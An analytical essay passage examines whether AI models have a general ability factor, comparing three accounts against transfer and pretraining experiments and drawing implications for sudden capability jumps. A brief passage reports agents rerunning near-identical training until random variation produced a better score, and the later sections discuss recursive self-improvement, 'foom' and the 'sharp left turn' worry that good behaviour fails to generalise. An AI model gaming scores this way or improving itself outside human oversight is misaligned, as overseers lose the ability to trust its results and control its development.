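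The model had therefore lost little or no ability to judge arguments, but its new skills had not improved that ability either. *LogicSkills* compares it to a student who has learned translation and model construction but not how to use them to assess an argument. Tredoux's objection to Thomson, that separate processes are of little use unless something organises them, applies here.

Forgetting also depends on the training method and the order of subjects. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a model that learned tool use through one form of self-imitation averaged 2.88% on science and mathematics, compared with 43.57% after reinforcement learning on the same task. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained in science and then mathematics scored 25.4% in science, down from 38.3% before the mathematics training. When mathematics came first, it scored 40.8% in science.

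In their basic forms, neither the single-cause account nor the sampling account predicts such losses, since improving a specific skill or a small process should leave other abilities unchanged or better. Mutualism does allow negative links between abilities. But forgetting may occur because all of a network's abilities share the same weights, a problem that none of the three accounts was designed to explain.

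### Changing the subjects in pretraining

Training after pretraining may only bring out abilities that a model already has, so changing the pretraining data is a better test of how abilities develop. Many developers include code in this data partly because they believe it teaches models to reason. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) supported this view and found that code did little harm to performance on other tasks.

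In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained models from scratch on a collection of 10 trillion tokens, then repeated the training with either code (programs without explanations) or mathematics removed. Including code improved programming scores but lowered mathematics scores by 14.38% overall, mostly on hard problems. Including mathematics improved competitive programming scores by up to 37% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17%.

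Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so adding code meant removing other text. Worse performance in mathematics could therefore come from having less explanatory text to learn from, rather than from harm done by code. They believe earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from documents combining programs, mathematics and explanations in words.

An earlier study, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), tested both replacing ordinary text with code and adding code to a fixed amount of ordinary text. In both cases, code improved arithmetic but worsened some tasks that require knowledge of language or the world. The harm therefore can't be due only to having less ordinary text, although adding code still reduced that text's share of the total.

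*The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that models with more code in their pretraining data did worse on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes (a correlation of −0.94 for models with about a billion parameters), but better on a test of social situations (0.51). Correlations across existing models can therefore mislead. HellaSwag scores usually rise with technical ability because stronger models are better at both, yet adding technical material to one model's training can lower its HellaSwag score.

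Models can also do best with a moderate amount of a subject in their training data. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, trained small models on data that was 70% ordinary Python code. The other 30% was a varying mixture of programming exercises and artificial tasks, such as searching and planning. With only artificial tasks in the mixture, the models solved 15.9% of HumanEval's problems within 20 attempts. They solved 19.5% with only programming exercises, and 22.6% when artificial tasks made up a quarter of the mixture. The last two figures differ by only about 5 of the 164 problems, so the benefit of mixing is less certain than the harm from using artificial tasks alone.

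Rubin also tested, for each of 27 artificial tasks, whether models did better when their training included more examples of that task. He detected this effect for only 14 tasks, or 8 after correcting for the number of comparisons. For most tasks, overall training progress explained improvement at least as well as practice on the task itself. This is some evidence that broad influences affect performance, but those influences could be shared processes as easily as one general ability.

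As a safety measure, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered a dangerous subject out of a model's pretraining data, and the model's other scores stayed about the same. This counts against a version of mutualism in which every subject strongly supports the rest. But the filtered facts are a tiny part of what a model normally learns, and all three accounts allow a model to lack specialist knowledge without losing anything else.

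### Whether early skills speed up later learning

The experiments closest to a test of mutualism teach a network one skill and then measure whether it learns others faster. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small, 254-million-parameter network to complete formal proofs before training it on any ordinary text. They then replaced the parts of the network that depend on vocabulary and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they first trained other copies to match brackets or to sort and combine lists, and gave some copies no preparation.

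| Preparation | Average on 17 simple language tasks | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 87.4% | 11.074 |
| Matching brackets | 80.3% | 11.074 |
| Sorting and combining lists | 76.8% | 11.088 |
| None | 77.3% | 11.183 |

The network trained first on proofs needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the unprepared network to reach an average of 80%. The comparison slightly favours preparation, because Cheng, Aletras and Valentino kept only tasks on which at least one prepared network reached 80%. Even so, training first on sorting lists gave no benefit on these tasks, so the content of the preparation mattered.

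The table is also evidence against the idea that prediction accuracy is the single cause of benchmark scores. The networks prepared with proofs and brackets predicted text equally well, but their scores on the simple tasks differed by 7 points, so something other than average prediction accuracy must account for the difference.

In the mutualism equations, an ability's starting value affects how quickly the abilities grow but not their final levels. On a grammar test called BLiMP, all four networks levelled off at nearly the same score after 10 to 25 billion tokens, as the equations predict. Scores on the 17 tasks were still rising when training ended, so the proof-trained network's lead on them might eventually have disappeared too. A simpler explanation of the head start, from sampling theory, is that proofs and language use some of the same processes, which the proof-trained network had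 already learned.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of artificial data. Networks briefly trained on such data first needed only 55% as much ordinary language data, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics to predict text as accurately as networks without that preparation. But different preparation helped different skills. Training on matching brackets raised accuracy at retrieving an item from a long list from 10% to 98%, while a simple pattern-updating rule was better preparation for adding numbers written backwards. The benefit vanished when the researchers shuffled the artificial data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) had also found that the skills that improved depended on the kind of data. A single general ability would not explain such specific benefits.

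Mutualism also predicts that abilities should improve more when they develop together. Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science and logic at the same time. Compared with models trained in one field, it scored 7.2 points higher in logic and 1.7 higher in science but 2.3 lower in mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on a mixture of six fields matched or beat training on the tested field alone. Both results are consistent with modest mutual help, but training on several fields also means more training in total.

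Some skills are useful only in combination. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained models to follow chains of two to four relationships between people, for example to find the employer of someone's friend. Models trained on both plain facts and worked examples of this reasoning did better on new questions than models trained on either alone. This resembles process overlap theory, in which a general process and specific knowledge multiply each other's effects.

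### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used copies of models saved during pretraining to see when each skill appears. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in very similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then knowledge and translation, and finally multistep reasoning.

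In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. If a combined task and its two parts appeared in random order, the combined task would come last about a third of the time, or in about 25 cases. The 54 cases include ties, which makes the comparison slightly too favourable, but the difference is large. Liu and colleagues found only three cases in which the combined task appeared before both of its parts.

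This does not show that learning the parts helped models learn the combination. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, it will get both right about 72% of the time, so the combination will reach an 80% threshold later even if learning one skill doesn't help with another. A single ability that rises steadily would also produce the same order in every model, since easy tasks would reach the threshold before hard ones. To test mutualism, researchers would have to withhold one part from training and see whether the combination appeared later.

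The learning curves suggest that combining skills is partly a skill of its own. Liu and colleagues could predict when a model would master a combined task from the learning curves of tasks that the model represented internally in a similar way. When they used only the curves of simple tasks, the average error grew by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the curves of other combined tasks apparently contain information that those of simple tasks lack.

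### Many discrete skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes an explanation for smooth improvement in language models that doesn't involve a general ability. In this theory, networks learn a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta, starting with those that are most frequently useful. Each quantum is either present or absent.

A smooth scaling law can result if usefulness falls in a regular way. Suppose that the value of the nth skill is proportional to 1/n². A network that has learned the first n skills is missing a total value of

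1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + ⋯ ≈ 1/n

Doubling the number of skills halves the part of the loss that comes from missing skills. The average loss falls smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly.

The theory also suggests another way to get a general factor. If all networks learned the same skills in the same order, the number of skills a network had learned would determine everything it could do. Scores on benchmarks that used skills from different parts of that order would then rise together, and a factor analysis might find one dominant factor, even though the skills did not overlap or help one another. Extra training on one skill, however, would improve only that skill.

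Later work has added connections between the skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the original theory with a "domino" model, in which one skill begins to develop when another is complete. For some patterns of skill frequency, the original theory predicts that loss falls faster with network size than with training time. The domino model predicts equal rates, which seems closer to published results, though the paper does not claim that the model fully describes scaling. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews evidence that a network sometimes needs broad training before it can learn a narrow skill, and that average loss can hide sudden improvements on particular groups of examples.

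These additions bring the theory closer to mutualism, though the help may go only from earlier skills to later ones. Discrete skills are also still hypothetical. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* acknowledges that a smooth underlying process might explain gradual improvement more simply.

### Shared parts inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a network for the shared processes that the sampling account assumes. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much each component contributed to different tasks. It then examined 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as judging the mood of a text and translating it. Training on one task usually made the model worse at the other, and performance fell further when the two tasks shared more components. When the researchers kept the shared components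 fixed during training, the model recovered part of the lost performance.

The recovery is good evidence that shared components caused some of the damage. It supports one part of the sampling account, that even very different tasks overlap. But in Thomson's model, practice strengthens shared processes and so improves both tasks, whereas in this experiment training adapted them to one task and made the other worse. Overlap might still help similar tasks, as it seemed to help the two numerical tasks in materials science.

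Other results suggest that some skills rely on their own parts of a network. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found that the internal channels most closely associated with mathematics or science stayed largely the same after different kinds of further training. But the same channel could serve both subjects, so this stability does not show that the two skills are separate.

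Jiang and colleagues came closer to switching off components. After training small networks on artificial data, they reset one type of layer to random values and kept the other. One type, the attention layers, moves information between positions in the text. In one case, keeping only these layers raised accuracy at finding an item in a list by 80 points more than keeping the whole network. The useful skill was in the attention layers, and the other layers interfered with it. With larger networks, attention layers helped more with pure code, and the other layers helped more with ordinary language.

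These experiments compare types of layer, which are very large parts of a model. Disabling much smaller parts would be closer to the studies of brain damage. The models in Zhao and colleagues' study would suit this well, because they send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks. If there is a single cause inside the network, disabling the part responsible should lower all the scores. If the sampling explanation is correct, disabling a component should lower scores on the tests that share it. If mutualism is correct, the damage should be local at first and spread only if training continues.

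### Comparing the results with the three accounts

Each account can explain most of these findings, but some need more help than others.

| Result | Single cause | Sampling | Mutualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic practice hardly improves puzzles | Fits if practice improved only a specific skill | Fits if the tests share few processes | Fits if the link is weak |
| Practice in any of four fields improves mathematics | Fits poorly, since other scores rose much less | Fits if mathematics uses processes from all four | Fits if all the links to mathematics are strong |
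| Numerical tasks help each other but not other tasks | Needs a narrower numerical factor | Fits | Fits |
| Early practice at proofs speeds up later learning | Fits if proofs raised general ability | Fits | Fits |
| Practice in one field harms another | Needs an added assumption | Needs an added assumption | Fits if some links are negative |

The single-cause account predicts that if training raises general ability, the gains on two tests the model has not practised should always be in the same ratio, whatever it practised instead. This is the experimental equivalent of Spearman's tetrads. Yang and colleagues found that science training raised mathematics scores by nearly six times as much as logic scores, while puzzle training raised mathematics scores by only 1.4 times as much. Percentage points are an imperfect scale and each figure may come from a single run, but the difference is so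 large that a general ability can't be all that carried over from one field to another.

Supporters of a single cause can reply that general ability comes from pretraining and that practice in one field improves only specific skills, so they would expect weak transfer after pretraining. This reply is reasonable, but it means that these experiments can't be evidence for a single cause either.

Sampling and mutualism fit well partly because they are flexible. With four fields, mutualism has twelve possible links, and Yang and colleagues' table contains twelve gains from one field to another, so the right links could reproduce any such table. Researchers could test mutualism more strictly by estimating the links from training in single fields and using them to predict the results of training in several. For sampling, they could measure which components two tasks share and predict the transfer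 between them. Researchers did something like this in the study of dissimilar tasks, and found that harm increased with overlap.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, mathematics scores rose quickly while the model was practising only logic or puzzles. This timing is some evidence for sampling over mutualism, but the shared process may have been as simple as finishing an answer in the right form.

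The experiments repeatedly found that gains on one task carried over to related tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest developer-effort explanation, in which no ability helps any other. That explanation remains plausible for distant fields, such as mathematics and law, where the experiments found little or no transfer. Scores in these fields correlate strongly across models, so something other than practice in one of them must be raising both.

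## What each account implies for sudden, broad gains in capability

Whatever raises scores in law and mathematics together might one day raise them, and many others, very quickly. Some AI safety researchers expect this to happen. In outline, they argue that:

1. Many of a system's abilities depend on one property.
2. An advance, such as a better training method or the system's own work on its design, can raise that property a lot in a short time.
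3. Many abilities can therefore jump together.

The first step concerns breadth and the second concerns speed. A general factor in benchmark scores is evidence for the first step at most.

### Where the argument comes from

In late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, a scenario they nicknamed "foom". The answer depends on how many further units of improvement, k, each unit lets a system find. If k is 0.5, the gains from one initial unit add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ⋯, or 2 units. If k is 0.9, they add up to 10, and if k is 1 or more, they have no limit.

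Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looked for evidence about these returns in human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs. He proposed that each side write down its return curves so that everyone could see which past observations would contradict them. When he announced the paper, he gave the growth of our ancestors' brains as an example. He took it as a sign that larger brains had become more worthwhile, presumably because their wiring had improved, and not as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size.

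Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the best-known recent version of the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in fields far from their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. His main worry is a separate prediction, that their good behaviour will not carry over to those fields.

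### Objections from Hanson, Christiano and others

Hanson mainly objects to the first step. He thinks a mind's power comes from many useful parts and a lot of knowledge, so no single insight improves everything. He expects different firms to find improvements and copy them from one another, so that progress spreads through the economy instead of happening quickly in one system. This view of the mind is close to Thomson's sampling account.

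Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the second step. He argues that before anyone builds a system that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as much effect. In 2018 he defined "slow takeoff" as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This is still fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

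Christiano also questions the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting our ancestors for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once other traits made it possible. But developers try to make every new model more useful than the last. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* similarly argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because genes don't record learning. Human knowledge began to accumulate quickly once people could teach their children. A neural network already keeps what it learns during training, so it has no equivalent obstacle.

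These are good reasons not to treat human evolution as a forecast, but they don't rule out a jump in capability from some other cause. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, finds grounds for both reassurance and concern, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. One commenter on the review expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, except in AI that improves itself without human involvement.

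### Human test scores as evidence about AI

In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea that intelligence is one fairly general faculty in both people and machines. One of his examples was the SAT, the American college admission test, on which math and verbal scores correlate at 0.72.

A critic replied that both halves of the SAT are written tests, and that people have a general factor largely because their brains have much the same design. AI systems can differ far more. It makes little sense to ask whether a language model is more intelligent than a self-driving car, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but couldn't represent a client over several meetings because it had no long-term memory. Developers have since filled many of those gaps, but the critic is still right that a correlation among people depends on how people differ, which may have little to do with how AI systems differ.

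A defender of Alexander's position responded that the amount of computation might play the role of g in AI systems, and that even if intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities, the argument for an intelligence explosion is only slightly weaker. The second point matters more here. An advance could improve many capacities at once without a single property behind them, so the dispute over g can't settle whether broad jumps are possible.

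### Why correlations contain no information about speed

Factor analysis does not use release dates, so the same table of scores gives the same loadings whether the models came out over ten years or ten weeks.

The mutualism equations show this especially clearly, because an ability's growth speed, a, does not affect its final level. If abilities grew ten times as fast in one set of models as in another, the two sets would have the same correlations once growth finished.

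Researchers need scores from different dates to measure how fast capabilities improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests watching for an acceleration in capability scores as an early sign that AI systems are improving themselves. In the paper's simulations, this method reliably detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months.

### Broad gains from a single cause

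A single cause makes broad gains easy, because raising it raises every score. But we can't tell from the single-cause equation how quickly the cause can change. If the cause is how accurately models predict text, it has usually improved slowly with more compute. OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026, but capability indices did not accelerate to match.

Steady improvement can look sudden on long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes the job 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. If reliability in law, accounting and programming all depended on the same property, a model could go from failing most such jobs to completing most of them in all three fields while that property rose smoothly. This broad jump in usefulness would be consistent with the continuous progress that Christiano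 expects.

### Widely used processes

Under the sampling account, the breadth of a gain depends on how many tasks use the improved process. In the earlier example, each test uses 640 of 1,000 processes. Raising one process by one standard deviation raises scores on about 64% of tests, but by only 0.04 standard deviations each.

A small improvement in every process has a much larger effect. Raising all 1,000 processes by 0.04 standard deviations raises every test score by one standard deviation, because the gains add up over the 640 processes that each test uses. A better training method might produce this kind of uniform improvement. Pure sampling requires the processes to vary independently, so it implies that uniform improvements have contributed little to the differences between models so far, though the next advance could still be uniform.

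Process overlap theory allows for a more abrupt gain, since a weak executive process can lower scores in every field at once. In the simplified formula from earlier, with all difficulties set at 0, a model with a specialist strength of 2 in law, medicine and programming but an executive strength of −2 answers about 10% of questions correctly in each field. If a new method raises its executive strength to 2, its score rises to 78% in all three. This jump would be broad but limited to fields the model already knew well. In a field where its specialist strength is −2, the same change raises its score only from 1% to 10%.

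### Feedback between abilities

Under mutualism, abilities amplify any gain they share. If the limits on all five abilities in the earlier example rise by one unit, each ability rises by that unit plus m times the rise in each of the other four, or 1/(1 − 4m) units in total.

The table shows how quickly this grows as the links get stronger. The last column covers the case where only one limit rises. It gives the gain on each of the other tests as a share of the gain on the test whose limit rose.

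| Link strength, m | Correlation between tests | Rise in every ability when all limits rise by 1 | Share of a single-field gain that reaches each other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.158 | 0.64 | 2.7 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.24 | 0.99 | 25 | 86% |

At m = 0.25 the formula no longer applies, because growth never stops. The arithmetic is the same as for reinvestment, with 4m in place of k. Near that point, strengthening the links slightly would raise abilities more than any likely improvement in a single field. Raising m from 0.20 to 0.24 would multiply every ability by five, even with the limits unchanged.

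The gain could be slow. If the five abilities have equal limits and the same growth speed, a, each follows an S-shaped curve and takes about 3.6/a to climb from its old level to 90% of its new one. This is 3.6 months if a is 1 per month, but 3.6 years if a is 1 per year. A finished model would also have to resume training before the feedback could operate.

If mutualism is right, correlations give some indication of how strong the feedback is. Very strong amplification among five abilities would make their scores almost perfectly correlated, but the average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data corresponds to an amplification of only about 3.2. Nobody knows how many abilities a language model has, though, and with 100 equally linked abilities the same correlation corresponds to about 16. Both figures are too high if model size causes some of the correlation.

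### Gains that developers pay for

If the developer-effort explanation is right, improving a model in one field doesn't improve it in others, so developers must pay for each gain separately. An accidental broad jump is therefore very unlikely, but a deliberate one is possible if a developer's resources grow quickly. In the earlier example, where scores rise with the logarithm of spending, a tenfold increase in the budget would raise scores in every field by about two standard deviations.

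AI systems that do research could have the same effect as a larger budget. A firm with cheap, capable research agents could assign them to law, medicine and programming at the same time. Each field would still need its own work, but that work would cost less. Yudkowsky's loop of reinvestment could therefore operate even if AI systems had no general ability, as long as they had the particular skills AI research requires.

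Some evidence suggests that a loop of this kind has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

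The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Because most of the tasks had clear answers, the estimate is better evidence of faster progress than of broad progress.

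### Epoch AI's index as a record of speed

Epoch AI's capability index can show whether progress has been sudden. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year before that introduction and by 14 points a year after it. Within each period, the trend is linear. (The 16.6 figure in the earlier comparison with loss is a different Epoch AI estimate.)

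The change between the periods is the closest thing to a jump in the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the highest score, 130.0, in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September, and o1 scored 142.7 in December. The best score rose 12.7 points in six months, a gain that would have taken about two years at the old rate. From then until August 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points.

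The exact timing is less certain than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024, before o1-mini came out. Epoch AI acknowledges that several smoothly accelerating curves also fit the data well, although the best fit combined a one-off jump with a faster trend afterwards.

Progress may have sped up again in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The September trend, extended to November, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval that reaches about 174. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, so the gain was 11.5 points in five months, about twice the usual rate. However, one model does not establish a trend, and the scores may not be strictly comparable because Epoch AI has changed the index's statistical method, as Barry (2026)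 explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

### How broad the gains from reasoning were

An index with one number per model cannot show whether a gain was broad. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Progress may have accelerated less in fields where answers are harder to check.

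A single cause should have raised scores on WeirdML V2 along with the rest, but the analysis found no acceleration on that benchmark. It could easily have missed a change, though, because the benchmark's data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

The other accounts explain this pattern more naturally. Under process overlap theory, reasoning at length could be a widely used process that helps most where a model already has the relevant knowledge. If developer effort is the explanation, progress accelerated where developers spent their money. To decide between these, researchers would need to know whether scores also accelerated in fields developers had neglected. The transfer experiments suggest they might have, but only in fields fairly close to mathematics and code.

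### Uneven success at research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents do its researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

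The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. We would expect similar increases if one ability were rising. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and better task choices could raise both success rates without any improvement in the agents.

Success also varied greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. This gap is not evidence against a single ability, because the second kind of task may be harder, and a person of any ability gets more easy questions right than hard ones. The relevant comparison is between gains in each type of work, which would require success rates for each type on at least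 two dates.

In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers described another kind of unevenness. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, but credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. If judgement is the bottleneck, process overlap theory implies that improving it could raise success across many kinds of research at once, since the agents already have much of the technical skill.

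Gains on benchmarks may also overstate gains in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used index scores to estimate the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models should complete with 80% success. These estimates were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Naam also reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

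If a single ability determined success at both benchmarks and research, we would expect progress on one to carry over to the other. Naam's comparison suggests that much of the progress on benchmarks does not carry over to research, perhaps because benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers. However, researchers tend to give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even if the agents' ability were rising quickly.

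## What each account implies for systems superhuman in one field

If one property lies behind all of a system's abilities, a system far better than people in one field should also be good at others. Yet some of the best-known AI systems are far better than people in one field and cannot answer a question about law. AlphaGo, which the AI company DeepMind trained on human games of Go and then on games against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaZero (2017) taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules, and became stronger at each than the best earlier programs. AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, which no person can do unaided.

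AlphaZero's training method was much more general than the systems it produced. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

Superhuman skill doesn't require broad ability in some fields. Each game of Go has a clear winner, and a program can play an unlimited number of practice games. AlphaFold could learn from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. Medicine and law offer fewer clear results and fewer examples to learn from, and both depend on understanding language and everyday life.

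All three accounts allow for such specialists. In the single-cause example with loadings of 0.8, the specific part of each score has a standard deviation of 0.6. A system with average general ability would need a specific part five standard deviations above average to score three standard deviations above average on one test. That would happen by chance in about one in 3.5 million systems, but DeepMind set out to build a specialist. In the sampling account, a test that uses 10 of the 1,000 processes would correlate at √(0.01 × 0.64), or 0.08, with one that uses 640, so a system could easily do very well on the narrow test and very badly on the broad one.

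### How specialists change the correlations

The factor analyses of language models leave these systems out because AlphaFold, for example, can't process a law exam and so has no score on it. Recording a zero would also be defensible, since it would answer no questions correctly. The invented percentage scores below show how much this choice can matter.

| System | Law | Go | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
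| Language model A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Language model B | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Language model C | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Language model D | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Language model E | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Go program | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Protein program | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Among the five language models, law scores correlate at 0.78 with Go scores and 0.95 with protein scores, and Go and protein scores correlate at 0.71. The first component accounts for 88% of the variance. Adding the two specialists, a Go program and a protein program, changes the three correlations to −0.24, −0.26 and −0.53, respectively. The first component's share falls to 51%, and it mainly separates the two specialists from each other.

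The effect is this large only because specialists make up two of the seven systems. If 591 language models had the same pattern of scores, adding the two specialists would lower the correlation between law and Go from 0.78 to 0.70.

A study of how language models differ doesn't need to include a Go program, but without such systems the general factor describes only language models, not AI systems in general. Anyone who cites it as evidence that machine intelligence is a single quantity should explain why they exclude AlphaFold.

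### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and weak research judgement

General-purpose models are uneven too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a new proof, made with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Models are much less impressive at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of agentic work.

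With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from guessing. *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and the researchers may be wrong about which projects would succeed. They discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, whereas the models worked alone. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

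Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, reaching 69%. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how closely each one answered it. Some of the gap may therefore come from models misjudging what the researchers value in a proposal, which could be easy to correct.

A test based on real outcomes is more favourable to the models. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate, fixed model wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to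 the literature in 540 submissions by models, and none in the experts' submissions either.

Whole research projects are harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Newer models that had probably read the paper describing the human method still fell short, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem.

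*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI models with the work researchers later published. The models matched researchers in the broad directions they chose but were far behind in concrete approaches. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models did ordinary work to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of the six lead Epoch AI's capability index.

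Some gaps are in areas other than mathematics and judgement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks but found it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the same model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

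### Possible reasons for the gaps

One explanation is that models do best where answers are easy to check. The proof assistant Lean checks whether each step of a proof is valid, so a model can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Research proposals can't be checked this way. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents can now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that much of AI research does not consist of such tasks.

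Jaffe and Sherburn tested this directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder version and might have slowed down just as much.

Training effort could also explain the gaps. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI companies pick a new benchmark once current techniques can make progress on it, then work on it directly. Companies have done less of this for research judgement. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a model on journals' past decisions. It judged research ideas correctly 59% of the time, compared with 42% for panels of experts. The result suggests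 that models can learn at least some of this judgement if trained to, although predicting what journals accept is not quite the same as recognising good ideas.

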